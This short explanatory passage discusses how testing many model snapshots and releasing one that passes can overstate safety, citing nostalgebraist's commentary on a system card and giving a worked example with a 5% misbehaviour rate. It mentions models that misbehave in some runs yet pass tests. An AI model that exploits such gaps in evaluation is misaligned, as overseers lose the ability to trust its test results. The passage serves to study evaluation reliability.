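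Tests of snapshots can also give a misleading picture of the model that a developer releases. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discusses a system card (a developer's report on a new model) that describes running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. The developer seems to train until a snapshot passes enough tests and then release it, although nostalgebraist notes that the card doesn't state this rule. If so, the released model passes because it was chosen for passing, and its results are weaker evidence of good conduct.

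Trial noise makes this worse. Suppose ten snapshots each misbehave in 5% of runs, and the developer tests each one twenty times. Each snapshot has a 36% chance of passing all twenty tests, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the developer releases a snapshot because it passed every test, it will still misbehave in 5% of runs.
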